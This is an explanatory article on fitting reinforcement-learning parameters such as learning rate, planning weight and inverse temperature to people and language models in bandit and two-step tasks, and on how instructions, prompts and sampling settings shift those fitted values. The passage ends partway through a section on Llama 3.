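# How prompts, personas and decoding settings change the learning parameters fitted to language models

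## What the fitted indices are and how a language model is tested

Psychologists often describe how a person learns by fitting a mathematical model to a record of that person's choices. The fit produces a few numbers, called fitted parameters or indices, which researchers interpret as traits, such as how quickly someone learns from a surprise or how far ahead they plan. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving the same tasks to large language models as text and interpreting the resulting numbers in the same way. But the same language model can yield a different "trait" on the same task when the experimenter rewords the text or changes the settings that turn the model's output into an answer. In *CogBench*, a set of seven psychology experiments adapted for language models, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) computed a score for planning ahead in five models, including GPT-4. The average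 score rose by 118.59% when they added an instruction to take a step back and abstract the key principles before answering, even though the task's rewards and rules stayed the same.

### The bandit task

The simplest task in this literature is the bandit task, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The participant picks one of two or more machines, sees what it pays, and picks again, often for a hundred rounds or more. Each machine has its own chance of paying, which the participant can learn only by trying it. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, work through a 1,000-round example with two machines, one that pays on 20% of plays and one that pays on 80%. In a "restless" bandit, the payoffs change during the game, so a participant who has found the better machine still has a reason to check the other one occasionally.

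The standard account of learning in a bandit keeps one running estimate, the value Q, for each machine. After an outcome r it corrects the value of the machine just played:

Q ← Q + α · (r − Q)

The bracket holds the prediction error, the gap between what the machine paid and what the learner expected. The learning rate α, a number from 0 to 1, is the fraction of that gap the learner adds to the estimate. If a machine with Q = 0.5 pays 1, the estimate rises to 0.6 with α = 0.2 and to 0.9 with α = 0.8. If the machine pays nothing on the next play, the two estimates fall to 0.48 and 0.18. With a high learning rate, the estimate therefore depends mostly on the last outcome or two, while with a low one it averages over a long history.

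### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed the two-step task to separate two kinds of learning. A model-free learner repeats whatever has paid off. A model-based learner uses an internal map of which choice leads where and plans with it. ("Model" in this pair of terms means that map, and has nothing to do with "language model".)

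Each trial has two stages. The participant first chooses between two options, here called A and B, which Daw and colleagues marked with Tibetan characters. The choice leads to one of two second-stage states, marked by colours and here called pink and blue. A leads to pink 70% of the time and to blue 30% of the time, B does the reverse, and these odds never change. The participant then chooses between two further options specific to that state, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift because the task adds a small random amount to each after every trial (standard deviation 0.025), keeping it between 0.25 and 0.75, so there is always something left to learn. Seventeen adults each played 201 trials in a brain scanner. They knew from training that each first-stage option usually led to one particular state and that the odds were fixed, but they didn't know which option favoured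 which state.

Suppose the participant picks A, lands in blue against the odds, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again because A came before the win. A model-based learner raises its value for the option chosen in blue and favours B, which leads to blue 70% of the time. If the win raises the value of the best blue option by 0.2, B's value rises by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and A's by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the model-based learner becomes more likely to switch to B. When a rare transition ends without a reward, the model-free learner becomes less likely to repeat its first choice, while the model-based learner becomes more likely to repeat it. After a common transition, both learners move in the same direction. Telling them apart therefore depends on the rare transitions, which occur in about 60 trials in a run of 201.

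Researchers have to infer the strategy from the pattern of choices, because total winnings are little help in identifying it. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated the task over a wide range of parameter settings and found essentially no relation between reliance on planning and the reward earned.

### The hybrid model and its parameters

Daw and colleagues assumed that people do both kinds of learning at once and choose on a weighted average of the results. Kool and colleagues write the model out in full. On the model-free side, the second-stage prediction error is the reward minus the value of the option taken. No money arrives at the first stage, so the value of the second-stage option stands in for it:

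δ₁ = Q_MF(second-stage option) − Q_MF(first-stage option)

δ₂ = r − Q_MF(second-stage option)

The first-stage value changes by α·δ₁ and then, once the reward arrives, by a further α·λ·δ₂. The parameter λ sets how much the final prediction error, δ₂, affects the value of the first choice.

On the model-based side, the value of a first-stage option is the value of the best option in each state, weighted by the odds of getting there:

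Q_MB(A) = 0.7 · max Q(pink) + 0.3 · max Q(blue)

The mixing weight w, between 0 and 1, joins the two:

Q_net = w·Q_MB + (1 − w)·Q_MF

The chooser only plans when w = 1 and only repeats rewarded choices when w = 0. The weight applies only to the first stage, because both kinds of learning give the same values at the second.

A last formula, the softmax, turns values into choice probabilities. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, give it with a repetition term:

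P(a) = exp(β·Q_net(a) + ρ·rep(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q_net(a′) + ρ·rep(a′))

The sum runs over the available options. The inverse temperature β measures how consistently choices follow the values. At β = 0 the chooser picks at random, and at large β it almost always takes the higher-valued option. The term rep(a) equals 1 for the first-stage option taken on the previous trial and 0 otherwise, so a positive ρ means that the chooser tends to repeat a choice regardless of its outcome. If a fit omits this term, the other parameters may reflect this repetition instead.

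The human estimates give a sense of scale. Daw and colleagues fitted a separate learning rate and inverse temperature for each stage.

| Index | What a higher value means | Median in Daw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight w | More weight on planned values | 0.39 |
| Learning rate α (first stage, second stage) | Each prediction error moves the value further | 0.54, 0.42 |
| Inverse temperature β (first stage, second stage) | Choices follow the values more closely | 5.19, 3.69 |
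| λ | The final reward counts for more in the first-stage value | 0.57 |

Model-free values had 61% of the weight in the median participant. Estimates of w varied considerably between people, with the middle half ranging from 0.29 to 0.59.

One choice shows how the pieces fit together. Take a chooser with β = 2 and w = 0.6 who has just won after the rare transition from A to blue. Planned values favour B by 0.4. Model-free values favour A by 0.2, so the difference for B is −0.2. Leave the repetition term at zero. The net difference is

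0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16

With only two options, as *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* sets out, the softmax depends on nothing except β times the value difference. That product, the logit, is 2 × 0.16 = 0.32, and the probability of choosing B is 1 / (1 + e^−0.32) = 0.58. (The numbers are stylised: 0.4 is the largest planned difference that 70/30 transitions allow when rewards are 0 or 1.)

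A chooser who only planned would pick B with probability 0.69, and one who only repeated rewarded choices would pick it with probability 0.40. But raising β from 2 to 5, with w still at 0.6, also gives 0.69, so this one trial cannot distinguish a pure planner from a more consistent version of the same mixed chooser. With β at 2 and w at 0.6, a repetition term of ρ = 0.32, which favours A because A was the last choice, would cancel the preference for B and bring the probability to 0.50. Distinguishing the parameters takes many trials in which the value differences vary, so what a task's indices can mean depends heavily on its length and design.

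### The stay-probability regression

A simpler analysis does without a learning model. Daw and colleagues also ran a logistic regression that predicts whether a participant stays with the same first-stage option on the next trial:

logit P(stay) = b₀ + b₁·reward + b₂·transition + b₃·(reward × transition)

In the regression, a reward is coded as +1 and no reward as −1, and a common transition as +1 and a rare one as −1. Their product is +1 after a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one, when a planner should repeat its last choice. A model-free learner produces a positive b₁, the reward term, and a b₃ near zero. A model-based learner produces a positive b₃, the reward × transition term, and many studies treat its size as an index of planning. In the original group, b₁ and b₃ were both clearly positive, as was the constant b₀, which measures a general tendency to repeat the last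 choice. Individually, 14 of the 17 participants had a positive b₁ and 10 had a positive b₃.

The regression uses only the previous trial, but a learner with a low learning rate is still influenced by much older outcomes. Gijsen and colleagues therefore used a version with the four preceding trials, which is less sensitive to the learning rate. They also cite work arguing that fitting the hybrid model can misclassify model-free behaviour as model-based, and the reverse. So even in people, the estimates of w and b₃ depend on assumptions about how the chooser learns, and a language model may violate those assumptions in ways that people do not.

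### Estimating the parameters and checking them

Maximum likelihood, the most common estimation method, finds the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable. For each trial, the model gives a probability to the choice the participant made. The researcher adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and selects the parameter values with the highest total. In the worked choice, picking B contributes log 0.58 = −0.55 and picking A contributes log 0.42 = −0.87, while a coin flip would contribute −0.69 either way.

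Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* that finding this highest total is a non-convex problem even for simple bandit models, so a search can settle on a local peak and miss the best solution. The usual remedy is to start the search from many places. In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) used 35 random starting points for each participant and kept the best result.

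Hierarchical Bayesian estimation fits all participants together. It assumes that each person's parameters come from a group distribution, and estimates the centre and spread of that distribution along with the individual values. A participant whose choices carry little information then gets an estimate close to the group average instead of an extreme one. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* reports that, in a task where the better option switches, estimates with a group-level prior were far more reliable than plain maximum-likelihood ones.

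Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, ran each of three language models 200 times per condition and treated the runs as a group of 200 simulated participants. Because all the runs of one model come from the same network, the spread between them reflects chance in the rewards and in the sampling of answers, not differences between individuals in a population.

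Whichever method they use, researchers should check that it can recover known parameters. In this check, called parameter recovery, they simulate choices from the learning model with parameters they have set, fit the model to those choices, and compare the estimates with the original values. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for the two-machine bandit and got good agreement for β between about 1 and 10. Outside that range, β was hard to recover and the estimates of α also got worse. When β is so high that the chooser takes the better option nearly every time, raising it further changes almost nothing in the data. Language models often choose with very little variation, so many of their fits are likely to fall in this high range, where β is hard to recover.

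How well parameters can be recovered also depends on the task. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* tested recovery with 200 simulated agents, each completing four blocks of 50 bandit trials, and found it strong. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues fitted active-inference models, which build exploration into the values, to simulated two-step data, and recovery of the inverse temperatures was poor in the standard versions of these models. Language models often complete much shorter versions of such tasks. *NeuReasoner* (2026) reports that the two-step task in CogBench has roughly 25 trials, which gives seven or eight rare transitions on average. Parameters fitted to so few trials may be unreliable even if a recovery test on 200 trials succeeded.

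Wilson and Collins stress that good recovery is still a best case, because the simulated chooser follows the fitted model and a real one may not. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) gives an example from the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to work. Under ordinary prompts, reinforcement learning was the best-fitting model for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1, but choices simulated from those fits generally failed to reproduce the language models' behaviour. Under a chain-of-thought variant, the best-fitting model for DeepSeek was one that tracks the opponent's past moves, and for GPT-4.1 it was one that also allows for the player's influence on the opponent. Choices simulated from these fits mostly did reproduce the behaviour. Comparing a learning rate across the two prompts would therefore have meant comparing parameters of different models, one of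 which described the behaviour badly.

### How a language model takes the task

Experimenters usually present the whole experiment as text. Wang and colleagues first tell the language model that it is a space explorer choosing between Planet X and Planet Y to find gold coins. In the next message, they list each earlier trial on its own line, with the planet visited and what was there, and ask where to go next. The message ends with the word "Planet", so the language model gives its choice by continuing the text. The experimenter's program reads the letter, draws the reward, adds a line to the list, and sends the longer text back. In the two-step version in CogBench, the language model makes two choices per trial, naming a planet and then the letter of an alien on it.

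Some details of the test directly affect the results. Wang and colleagues let the language model produce a single token, the unit of text that such models handle. If the token was neither X nor Y, they coded the answer as a failed choice with zero reward and kept it in the analysis. Instructions can also differ in how much they reveal about the task's structure. The sample instructions in *Cross-Centaur* (2026) say that an option in the four-armed restless bandit may give high rewards now and low rewards later, while those for the two-armed bandit say that the rewards will not change. A participant who knows whether the rewards can change has a reason to use a different learning rate from the start.

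The list of past trials takes the place of a person's memory and learning. Coda-Forno and colleagues rely on it entirely and do not train the language models on the task, so the network's weights do not change between trials. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) considers this a problem. It argues that an agent needs three things to perform the two-step task: incremental learning from feedback, a way to evaluate choices through the transition structure, and a memory that links the first decision to the outcome. It takes the learning requirement to mean that the agent's parameters update during the task. Wang and colleagues defend the use of cognitive models on pragmatic grounds, since such models can be useful before anyone understands the underlying mechanism. Both positions are tenable if a learning rate fitted to a language model is treated only as a summary of how its next choice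 depends on the outcomes in the list. The fit cannot show whether anything inside the network resembles a running value with a prediction error.

The experimenter makes four decisions that the learning model leaves out. The wording covers the instructions, the cover story, the names of the options and the way the text reports past outcomes. The persona is the character or goal that the prompt assigns, such as the space explorer. The decoding settings control how random the answer is. The sampling temperature T divides the language model's raw token scores (its logits) before sampling, and top-p restricts sampling to the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either setting may shift the fitted β. The readout is what the experimenter counts as the choice, which can be a sampled answer, the probabilities of the answer tokens or a stated number.

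Human experiments involve some of the same decisions, but a human participant exists before the instructions are written. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, observe that a language model's prompt is both the measuring instrument and part of the respondent. They gave two personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models, varying the prompts with wordings meant to be equivalent. In most of the models, rephrasing the task instruction or swapping the answer symbols (numerals for letters, for example) changed the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the question did. For a substantial share of the questions, such changes explained more of the variation than the choice among five different personas. The study used only questionnaires and models of at most 14 billion parameters, so the result does not carry over directly to learning tasks or to larger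 systems. Still, it suggests that assuming an index keeps its meaning when the prompt changes is risky. Psychometricians call this property measurement invariance, which means that the same level of a trait gives the same distribution of scores in every group or testing condition. *Position* (2025) treats it as necessary for any valid comparison between populations.

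## People in the two-step task: fuller instructions and a different mixing weight

Psychologists encountered the invariance problem in people before anyone fitted w to a language model. Healthy adults usually make choices in the two-step task that reflect a mixture of model-based planning and model-free habit learning, as participants did in Daw and colleagues' original study. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) kept the original transition and reward probabilities but explained the task more fully. Their participants' choices were mainly model-based, with little if any simple model-free influence.

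### The magic carpet and the spaceship

In a blog post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, the two researchers say they came to study instructions after an earlier experiment on habits produced negative effects of reward, which neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task. A version of the task for children gave them the idea of replacing abstract symbols and numerical probabilities with a story about physical causes. They expected less confusion, but were surprised that all the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

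In the magic-carpet version, the participant is a musician who earns gold coins by playing the flute to genies. The first-stage options are two carpets, the second-stage states are Blue Mountain and Pink Mountain, and each mountain has two lamps to choose from, with a genie in each. A magician has enchanted each carpet to fly to one of the mountains, but on 30% of flights strong winds there force it to land on the other. In the story, the chance of a coin drifts because each genie's interest in music changes over time, and the carpets swap sides on the screen because the musician unrolls them in different places. A second version, with spaceships, also gave a reason for the rare transitions.

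Forty-five people took part, 21 in one version and 24 in the other. In their conference poster *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) compared these participants' fitted weights with those of Daw and colleagues' 17 participants and of 206 people whom Kool and colleagues had tested on the original task.

| Data | Median w | Middle half of participants |
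|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues | 0.39 | from 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Kool and colleagues, original task | 0.27 | from 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpet | 0.76 | from 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceship | 0.79 | from 0.51 to 0.85 |

The median weight in the story versions was about twice that of the original group and nearly three times that of the larger group. In the stay-probability regression, the reward × transition term, the usual index of planning, was also 5.9 times larger in each story version than in Kool and colleagues' data, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 4.5 to 7.3.

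These comparisons are between separate experiments, and nobody randomly assigned participants to the short or the full explanation. Kool and colleagues recruited theirs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, where people may pay less attention. That can't fully explain the difference, because Daw and colleagues tested theirs in a brain scanner and also got a low median. It is harder to tell which part of the fuller instructions made the difference. In *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making*, Crombie, Azar and colleagues (2023) adapted the carpet task, and their participants received training as well as a better story: a tutorial, a quiz of seven multiple-choice questions and 25 practice trials in which they could see whether each flight had gone to its usual destination.

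### How a planner with a wrong model looks model-free

Feher da Silva and Hare explain the usual mixture by proposing that many participants plan, but with a wrong idea of how the task works. The standard analyses assume that a model-based learner has the correct model. A learner with a wrong model makes choices that depart from the predicted pattern, and the analysis can attribute the departure to model-free learning.

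In one of the wrong models they simulated, the agent only plans, but its learning rate is 0.8 after a common transition and 0.2 after a rare one. A person might learn this way if they dismissed whatever followed a rare transition as a fluke. Suppose the agent values the better option in pink and the better option in blue at 0.5 each, and the other options at zero. It picks A, which usually leads to pink.

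If it lands in pink and wins, the value of the pink option rises to 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. The planned value of A is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 and the planned value of B is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, so A leads by 0.16. If it lands in blue and wins, the value of the blue option rises only to 0.6, and B leads by 0.04. The table compares A's lead in all four cases with A's lead for a planner who learns at a rate of 0.5 throughout.

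| What happened after choosing A | A's lead, rates of 0.8 and 0.2 | A's lead, single rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Common transition, no reward | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Rare transition, reward | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Rare transition, no reward | +0.04 | +0.10 |

For the planner with a single rate, the two rewarded cases average to zero, and so do the two unrewarded ones, so reward alone has no effect on whether it stays with A. For the agent with two rates, the rewarded cases average +0.06 and the unrewarded ones −0.06, so it tends to repeat a rewarded choice. Researchers take this reward effect as a sign of model-free learning, but this agent does no model-free learning. The interaction between reward and transition is the same size in both columns. A hybrid model with one learning rate for the second stage has no parameter for the difference between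 transitions, so it fits the pattern better by giving model-free values some weight, and w falls below 1.

Another of their agents believes that one first-stage symbol, A, is unlucky and halves the value of whatever comes after it. When the agent picks B, lands in blue as usual and wins, and the win adds 0.2 to the value of the blue option, B gains 0.14 and A only 0.03. If B leads to pink against the odds and the agent wins there, A gains 0.07 and B gains 0.06, so the agent is only slightly less inclined to pick B again. On average, then, wins after picking B favour repeating it. The opposite holds for A, but the agent seldom picks A, so most trials involve B and the data show a positive effect of reward. Feher da Silva and Hare ran 1,000 agents of each of the two kinds for 1,000 trials. The regression and the hybrid fit both classified these pure planners as mixtures.

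Simulations show only that such a mistake is possible, but the spaceship data offer some evidence that real participants make it. In that version, different first-stage displays could have the same meaning. A model-free learner attaches value to the particular thing it chose, so a reward should have more influence when the same display comes back. Feher da Silva and Hare found that it had about as much influence when a different display with the same meaning came next, which fits a mistaken belief about the task better than a habit. In both story versions, they also found a substantial mismatch between the hybrid model's predictions and the actual influence of the four preceding trials. The high weights in the first table therefore come from a model that describes these participants imperfectly, and their exact values are less reliable than the direction of the change.

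### A group that did not know what drove the transitions

Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, used a task in which people could easily learn the wrong model. The first-stage options were coloured shapes. The colour determined the 70/30 odds of reaching each second-stage state, and the shape had no effect. The experimenters explained this to the first group. They told a second group of 21 people only that the coloured shape they chose would affect which shapes came next.

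The 26 people analysed in the instructed group showed the usual mixture over 256 trials, with a strong effect of reward on repeating a colour (t = 16.7) and a strong reward × transition interaction (t = 12.7). In the uninstructed group, the effect of reward was still clear (t = 4.65), but the interaction was absent (t = 0.33, p = 0.74). Nine of the 21 people in this group had a planning score above zero, about as many as expected by chance.

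When debriefed, many people in the uninstructed group described complicated rules they had invented, such as that shapes with an odd number of sides gave better rewards. They also tended to return to a shape after it had been rewarded. These people had models of the task, but not the one the analysis tests for, and planning around shapes has no systematic effect on an interaction term computed from colours. But a false rule about shapes would not by itself send people back to a rewarded colour, so ordinary model-free learning may account for part of the result. The comparison is also weakened by the use of separate cohorts and by uneven exclusions. Doody and colleagues dropped two people from the instructed group for failing to show model-based choice and no one from the other group, although they report that the exclusions did not affect the core findings.

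They mainly wanted to know when people use their knowledge of the transitions. The hybrid model assumes that a planner uses it at the moment of choice, by working forward from each option. But a learner could use it earlier, when the reward arrives. If A leads to blue through a rare transition and a reward follows, the learner can immediately raise the stored value of B, the option that usually leads to blue. On the next trial, it can then pick the option with the higher stored value without any planning. Both methods give the same first-stage choices, so neither w nor the interaction term can distinguish them.

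Doody and colleagues looked for this second route by having participants rate how rewarding the irrelevant shapes were. In the instructed group, the ratings depended on the combination of reward and transition (p = 0.010). The best single predictor of a change in rating was a prediction error for the option that usually leads to the state reached, though it was only slightly better than the best purely model-free predictor. In the uninstructed group, the ratings depended on reward alone. A high w is therefore good evidence that someone uses the transition structure, but much weaker evidence that they look ahead.

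### Changing the payoffs along with the story

Kool and colleagues also set their revised task in space, but they revised it for a different reason: they wanted planning to earn more reward. Planning earns nothing extra in the original task, which they traced to five features of its design.

With reward chances kept between 0.25 and 0.75, two options differ by only about 0.17 on average, so a good choice gains little. The chances also drift so slowly that a model-free learner can keep up. Rare transitions send a well-planned choice to the wrong state 30% of the time. Each second-stage state has two options, so both states are likely to contain a decent one, and the first choice matters less. A simple win or loss also gives little information about how good an option is. Fixing any one of these problems helped only a little in their simulations, so they changed them together.

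*Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (Lei and Solway, 2022) describes the revised task, in which each trial starts with one of two pairs of rockets. Each rocket always flies to the same planet, each planet has a single option, and the payoff is between −4 and 5 points. Because there are no rare transitions to distinguish the two strategies, the task tests whether learning carries over from one pair to the other. *Effects of dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism*, a drug experiment with the same task, explains the reasoning. If rockets A and C fly to the same planet but belong to different pairs, a model-based learner raises its estimate of C after a good result with A, while a model-free learner doesn't change its estimate of C until it flies C itself.

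People relied more on planning in this version (199 participants) than in the original (206). Kool and colleagues read this as a response to the incentive, and Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *When models matter* that the demands of the environment guide which strategy people use. But the revised task is also easier to understand. It has no rare transitions for participants to misinterpret, so Feher da Silva and Hare's account would predict a higher weight even if the incentive had no effect. The change in w is consistent with both explanations, and it isn't evidence about the effect of a story because so much else changed.

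### Whether instructions change the strategy itself

If Feher da Silva and Hare are right, people already plan under the usual instructions, but those instructions distort the measurement. Alternatively, a fuller explanation may make people plan more, in which case w measured their planning accurately under both sets of instructions. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, tested this more directly by giving the same people the same task before and after an explanation.

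Their task had four circles on a screen, 80/20 transitions and one option in each second-stage state. Participants started with no information about how it worked. They played three sessions of 300 trials, and the experimenters then explained the structure to some of them before a fourth. In the first session, the healthy volunteers' choices depended strongly on reward (coefficient 1.17), with no clear interaction between reward and transition (0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero). After 900 trials, only 10 of 67 met a statistical test for model-based learning. Of the remaining 57, 21 of the 41 who received the explanation switched to model-based learning, compared with 1 of the 16 who continued without it.

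Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues doubt that people in the early sessions were planning with a wrong model of the task, for two main reasons. Feher da Silva and Hare's simulated agents with wrong models still show a strong reward × transition interaction, but the participants in these sessions showed none. Reward also affected choices from the first trials, before people could plausibly have formed a theory of the task, let alone one that imitated model-free learning exactly. Three agents with incorrect beliefs also fitted the data worse than the standard models did.

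Even in the first session, people pressed the second key faster after a common transition than after a rare one (399 against 514 milliseconds). They had learned something about the transitions but were not yet using it to choose. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that an accurate model of the task makes planning more reliable and so more worth the effort. If so, explaining the task changes the strategy itself.

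They concede that this is only indirect evidence about the original task. That matters because their participants began with no explanation, while Daw and colleagues' participants began with one they could misread. Model-free learning may well dominate in the first situation and muddled planning in the second.

Besides changing the weight on planning, the explanation raised the tendency to repeat the last choice and lowered λ, the influence of the final reward on the first-stage value. Both changes were significantly larger than in the group without an explanation. The authors suspect that people repeated themselves more because they now knew that the better side seldom changed. A difference in the repetition parameter between the two conditions therefore reflects the instructions rather than a trait of the participants.

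The near-pure planning of the carpet group did not replicate in a larger sample. When other researchers gave the carpet task with the same instructions to 59 students, the choices again looked like a mixture of planning and model-free learning. Both w and the interaction term were clearly lower than in the original carpet group, and excluding students who failed a comprehension question made no meaningful difference. In another group of 59, the carpets and lamps stayed in fixed positions, so each option always went with the same key. Reward had a slightly larger effect on repeating a choice in this group (one-tailed p = 0.04), as expected if part of that effect is a motor habit, but w hardly changed. So some model-free influence probably remains even when the task is well explained, and one of the two standard indices can show an increase in that influence without the other.

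Differences between people can also remain after fuller instructions. Crombie and colleagues used the carpet instructions to make sure that their 61 participants understood the task, and women with post-traumatic stress disorder still generally showed less model-based behaviour than women without it. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, the comparison depended on the instructions. Earlier work with the original task had found less planning in people with the disorder. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues found that 46 patients with the disorder learned less about the transitions from experience than healthy volunteers did, but after the explanation the weight on planning rose about as much in the patients as in the volunteers, with no significant difference between them. A researcher who tested only before the explanation could have mistaken the patients' difficulty in discovering the structure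 for an inability to plan, and would have missed the difference between the groups by testing only afterwards.

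## GPT-3 and CogBench in the two-step task

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022; journal version 2023), Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, on a series of well-known psychology experiments. They concluded from its choices in one of these, the two-step task, that it relied on a deliberate, model-based approach. In 2024, CogBench used the same version of the task to score 35 language models on "model-basedness". The wording of that version matters because, in people, fuller instructions were associated with roughly twice the median w.

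### GPT-3 and the spaceship story

In the story, GPT-3 travels to foreign planets in search of treasure. Each round it boards a spaceship to planet X or Y, picks one of two aliens there to trade with, and receives either treasures or junk. The 70/30 transitions and slowly drifting chances of reward follow Daw and colleagues' design.

Coda-Forno and colleagues followed the same method in CogBench and print an example of the prompt. The instructions say that the aliens' chances of giving treasure change and that the goal is to collect as many treasures as possible, but they leave out the 70/30 odds. A diary follows, with one line per past round: the ship boarded, the planet reached, the alien and the result. Each ship is named after the planet it usually reaches, so the model doesn't have to learn this from experience, as Daw and colleagues' participants did. The diary does show that ships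 sometimes land on the wrong planet.

GPT-3 played 200 runs of 20 rounds at a sampling temperature of 0. It was less likely to repeat its choice of ship after finding treasure through a rare transition (t(1982) = −6.16, p < 0.001) and more likely to repeat it after a rare transition that ended in junk (t(1814) = 2.33, p = 0.01). This is the pattern expected of a planner. Binz and Schulz based their conclusion on these two tests and did not fit w.

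The degrees of freedom, given in brackets, imply that the two tests together used all 3,800 pairs of consecutive rounds in the 200 runs of 20 rounds. The first test therefore seems to compare rare with common transitions after treasure, and the second to do the same after junk. If so, the tests are evidence that GPT-3's choices depended on the transition as well as the reward, but they cannot exclude a model-free component. A hybrid chooser with the median human weight of 0.39 would also stay less often after a rare win than after a common one, and with enough trials both tests would give significant results for it. A model-free component would appear as an overall difference in how often GPT-3 stayed after rewarded and unrewarded rounds, for which Binz and Schulz report no test.

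They pointed out that the result was hard to reconcile with GPT-3's behaviour on other tasks. The three puzzles in the Cognitive Reflection Test tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and GPT-3 gave that answer every time. It also failed a causal reasoning task that a system should be able to do if it learns how its environment works and reasons with that knowledge. Its predictions stayed the same when they reversed the direction of cause between two chemical substances in the prompt.

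### What the CogBench score measures

Coda-Forno and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0 and limited each answer to one token. By default, each model played 100 runs of 20 days, slightly fewer than the roughly 25 rounds that *NeuReasoner* attributes to the benchmark. The score is the reward × transition coefficient from the stay-probability regression, rescaled so that 0 corresponds to a random agent and 1 to the average person.

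GPT-4 scored well above 1, and the other proprietary models that could do the task scored at least as high as people. Larger models tended to score higher (standardised effect 0.48, p < 0.001). Neither the amount of training data nor training on code had a clear effect. The analysis used best guesses for the sizes of the proprietary models, including 1,760 billion parameters for GPT-4.

GPT-4 could score above the human average by giving planned values more weight (a higher w), learning faster from each result (a higher α), or following its values more consistently (a higher β). A sampling temperature of 0 may encourage the last of these. All three matter because the reward × transition effect is roughly proportional to w × α × β. If an alien valued at zero gives treasure worth 1, the planned value of the ship that usually goes to that planet then exceeds the other ship's by 0.7α − 0.3α =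 0.4α. The hybrid model multiplies this advantage by w, and the softmax multiplies it again by β.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also suggest that good performance in the task can indicate model-basedness, since the models that solved it scored high on model-basedness. But they note in an appendix that planning earns no extra reward in this design, so the association may simply reflect which models could follow the prompt.

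### Adding an instruction to reason first

In a further experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues added one of two instructions to the end of the question. For chain-of-thought prompting, they asked the model to break the problem into smaller steps and reason through each one. For take-a-step-back prompting, they asked it to identify the key concepts and principles first, then reason with them. They tested both instructions on GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's LLaMA-2, and compared the results with the same models' answers to the plain prompt.

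Chain-of-thought raised model-basedness by 64.59%, compared with 118.59% for take-a-step-back. CogBench tested these instructions on only one other measure, accuracy in a probability puzzle, meaning how close an estimate came to the correct Bayesian answer. Chain-of-thought helped more there, raising accuracy by 9.01%, compared with 3.10% for take-a-step-back. CogBench did not repeat its other tasks with these instructions, so their effects on the learning rate and on optimism bias, the tendency to learn more from good surprises than from bad ones, are unknown.

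Take-a-step-back prompting multiplies the coefficient by about 2.19 on the same task, but the published score cannot distinguish between two explanations. The language model may plan more, which would correspond roughly to a rise in w from 0.40 to 0.87 with α and β unchanged. Or it may plan exactly as much as before but choose less erratically, which would correspond to a rise in β from 2 to about 4.4 with w and α unchanged.

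Coda-Forno and colleagues think that stepping back may help a language model to represent the abstract structure of the problem, though they call the analysis an initial observation. Other explanations are possible because adding the instruction also changed the amount of text produced before the choice and the readout. The language model had to answer in a single token without the instruction, but with it could write up to 300 tokens before giving a final answer in a set format. Some models became erratic once they could write freely. A control condition in which the models wrote the same amount about something irrelevant would have helped to separate the effects of these changes. The difference between the two instructions is more informative because both allowed the longer answer, but the percentages are weighted averages over only five models.

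Whatever the cause, the effect is large enough to matter when comparing models. A 1.8-fold difference in score between two language models is smaller than the average change from adding the take-a-step-back instruction to a single model's prompt. Giving every model the same prompt makes the comparison fairer, but a different prompt could still change the ranking if some models gain more from it than others.

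### Llama as an "optimal reinforcement learning agent"

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, dropped the treasure story and told Llama 3 70B, another model from Meta, that it was "an optimal reinforcement learning agent" playing a game for points. In each episode, going left or right led to an apple or an orange, and a second choice of left or right gave Llama a number of points and ended the episode. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes at a sampling temperature of 1, with random choices in the first seven episodes to help it explore.

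They then compared three models of Llama's choices. A Q-learner passes the value of the second step back to the first, a myopic learner uses only the immediate reward, and a repetition model favours whatever Llama had chosen most often. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the total from maximum likelihood estimation with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Model of Llama's choices | Negative log-likelihood |
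|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2,729 |
| Myopic learning | 2,864 |
| Repetition | 5,745 |

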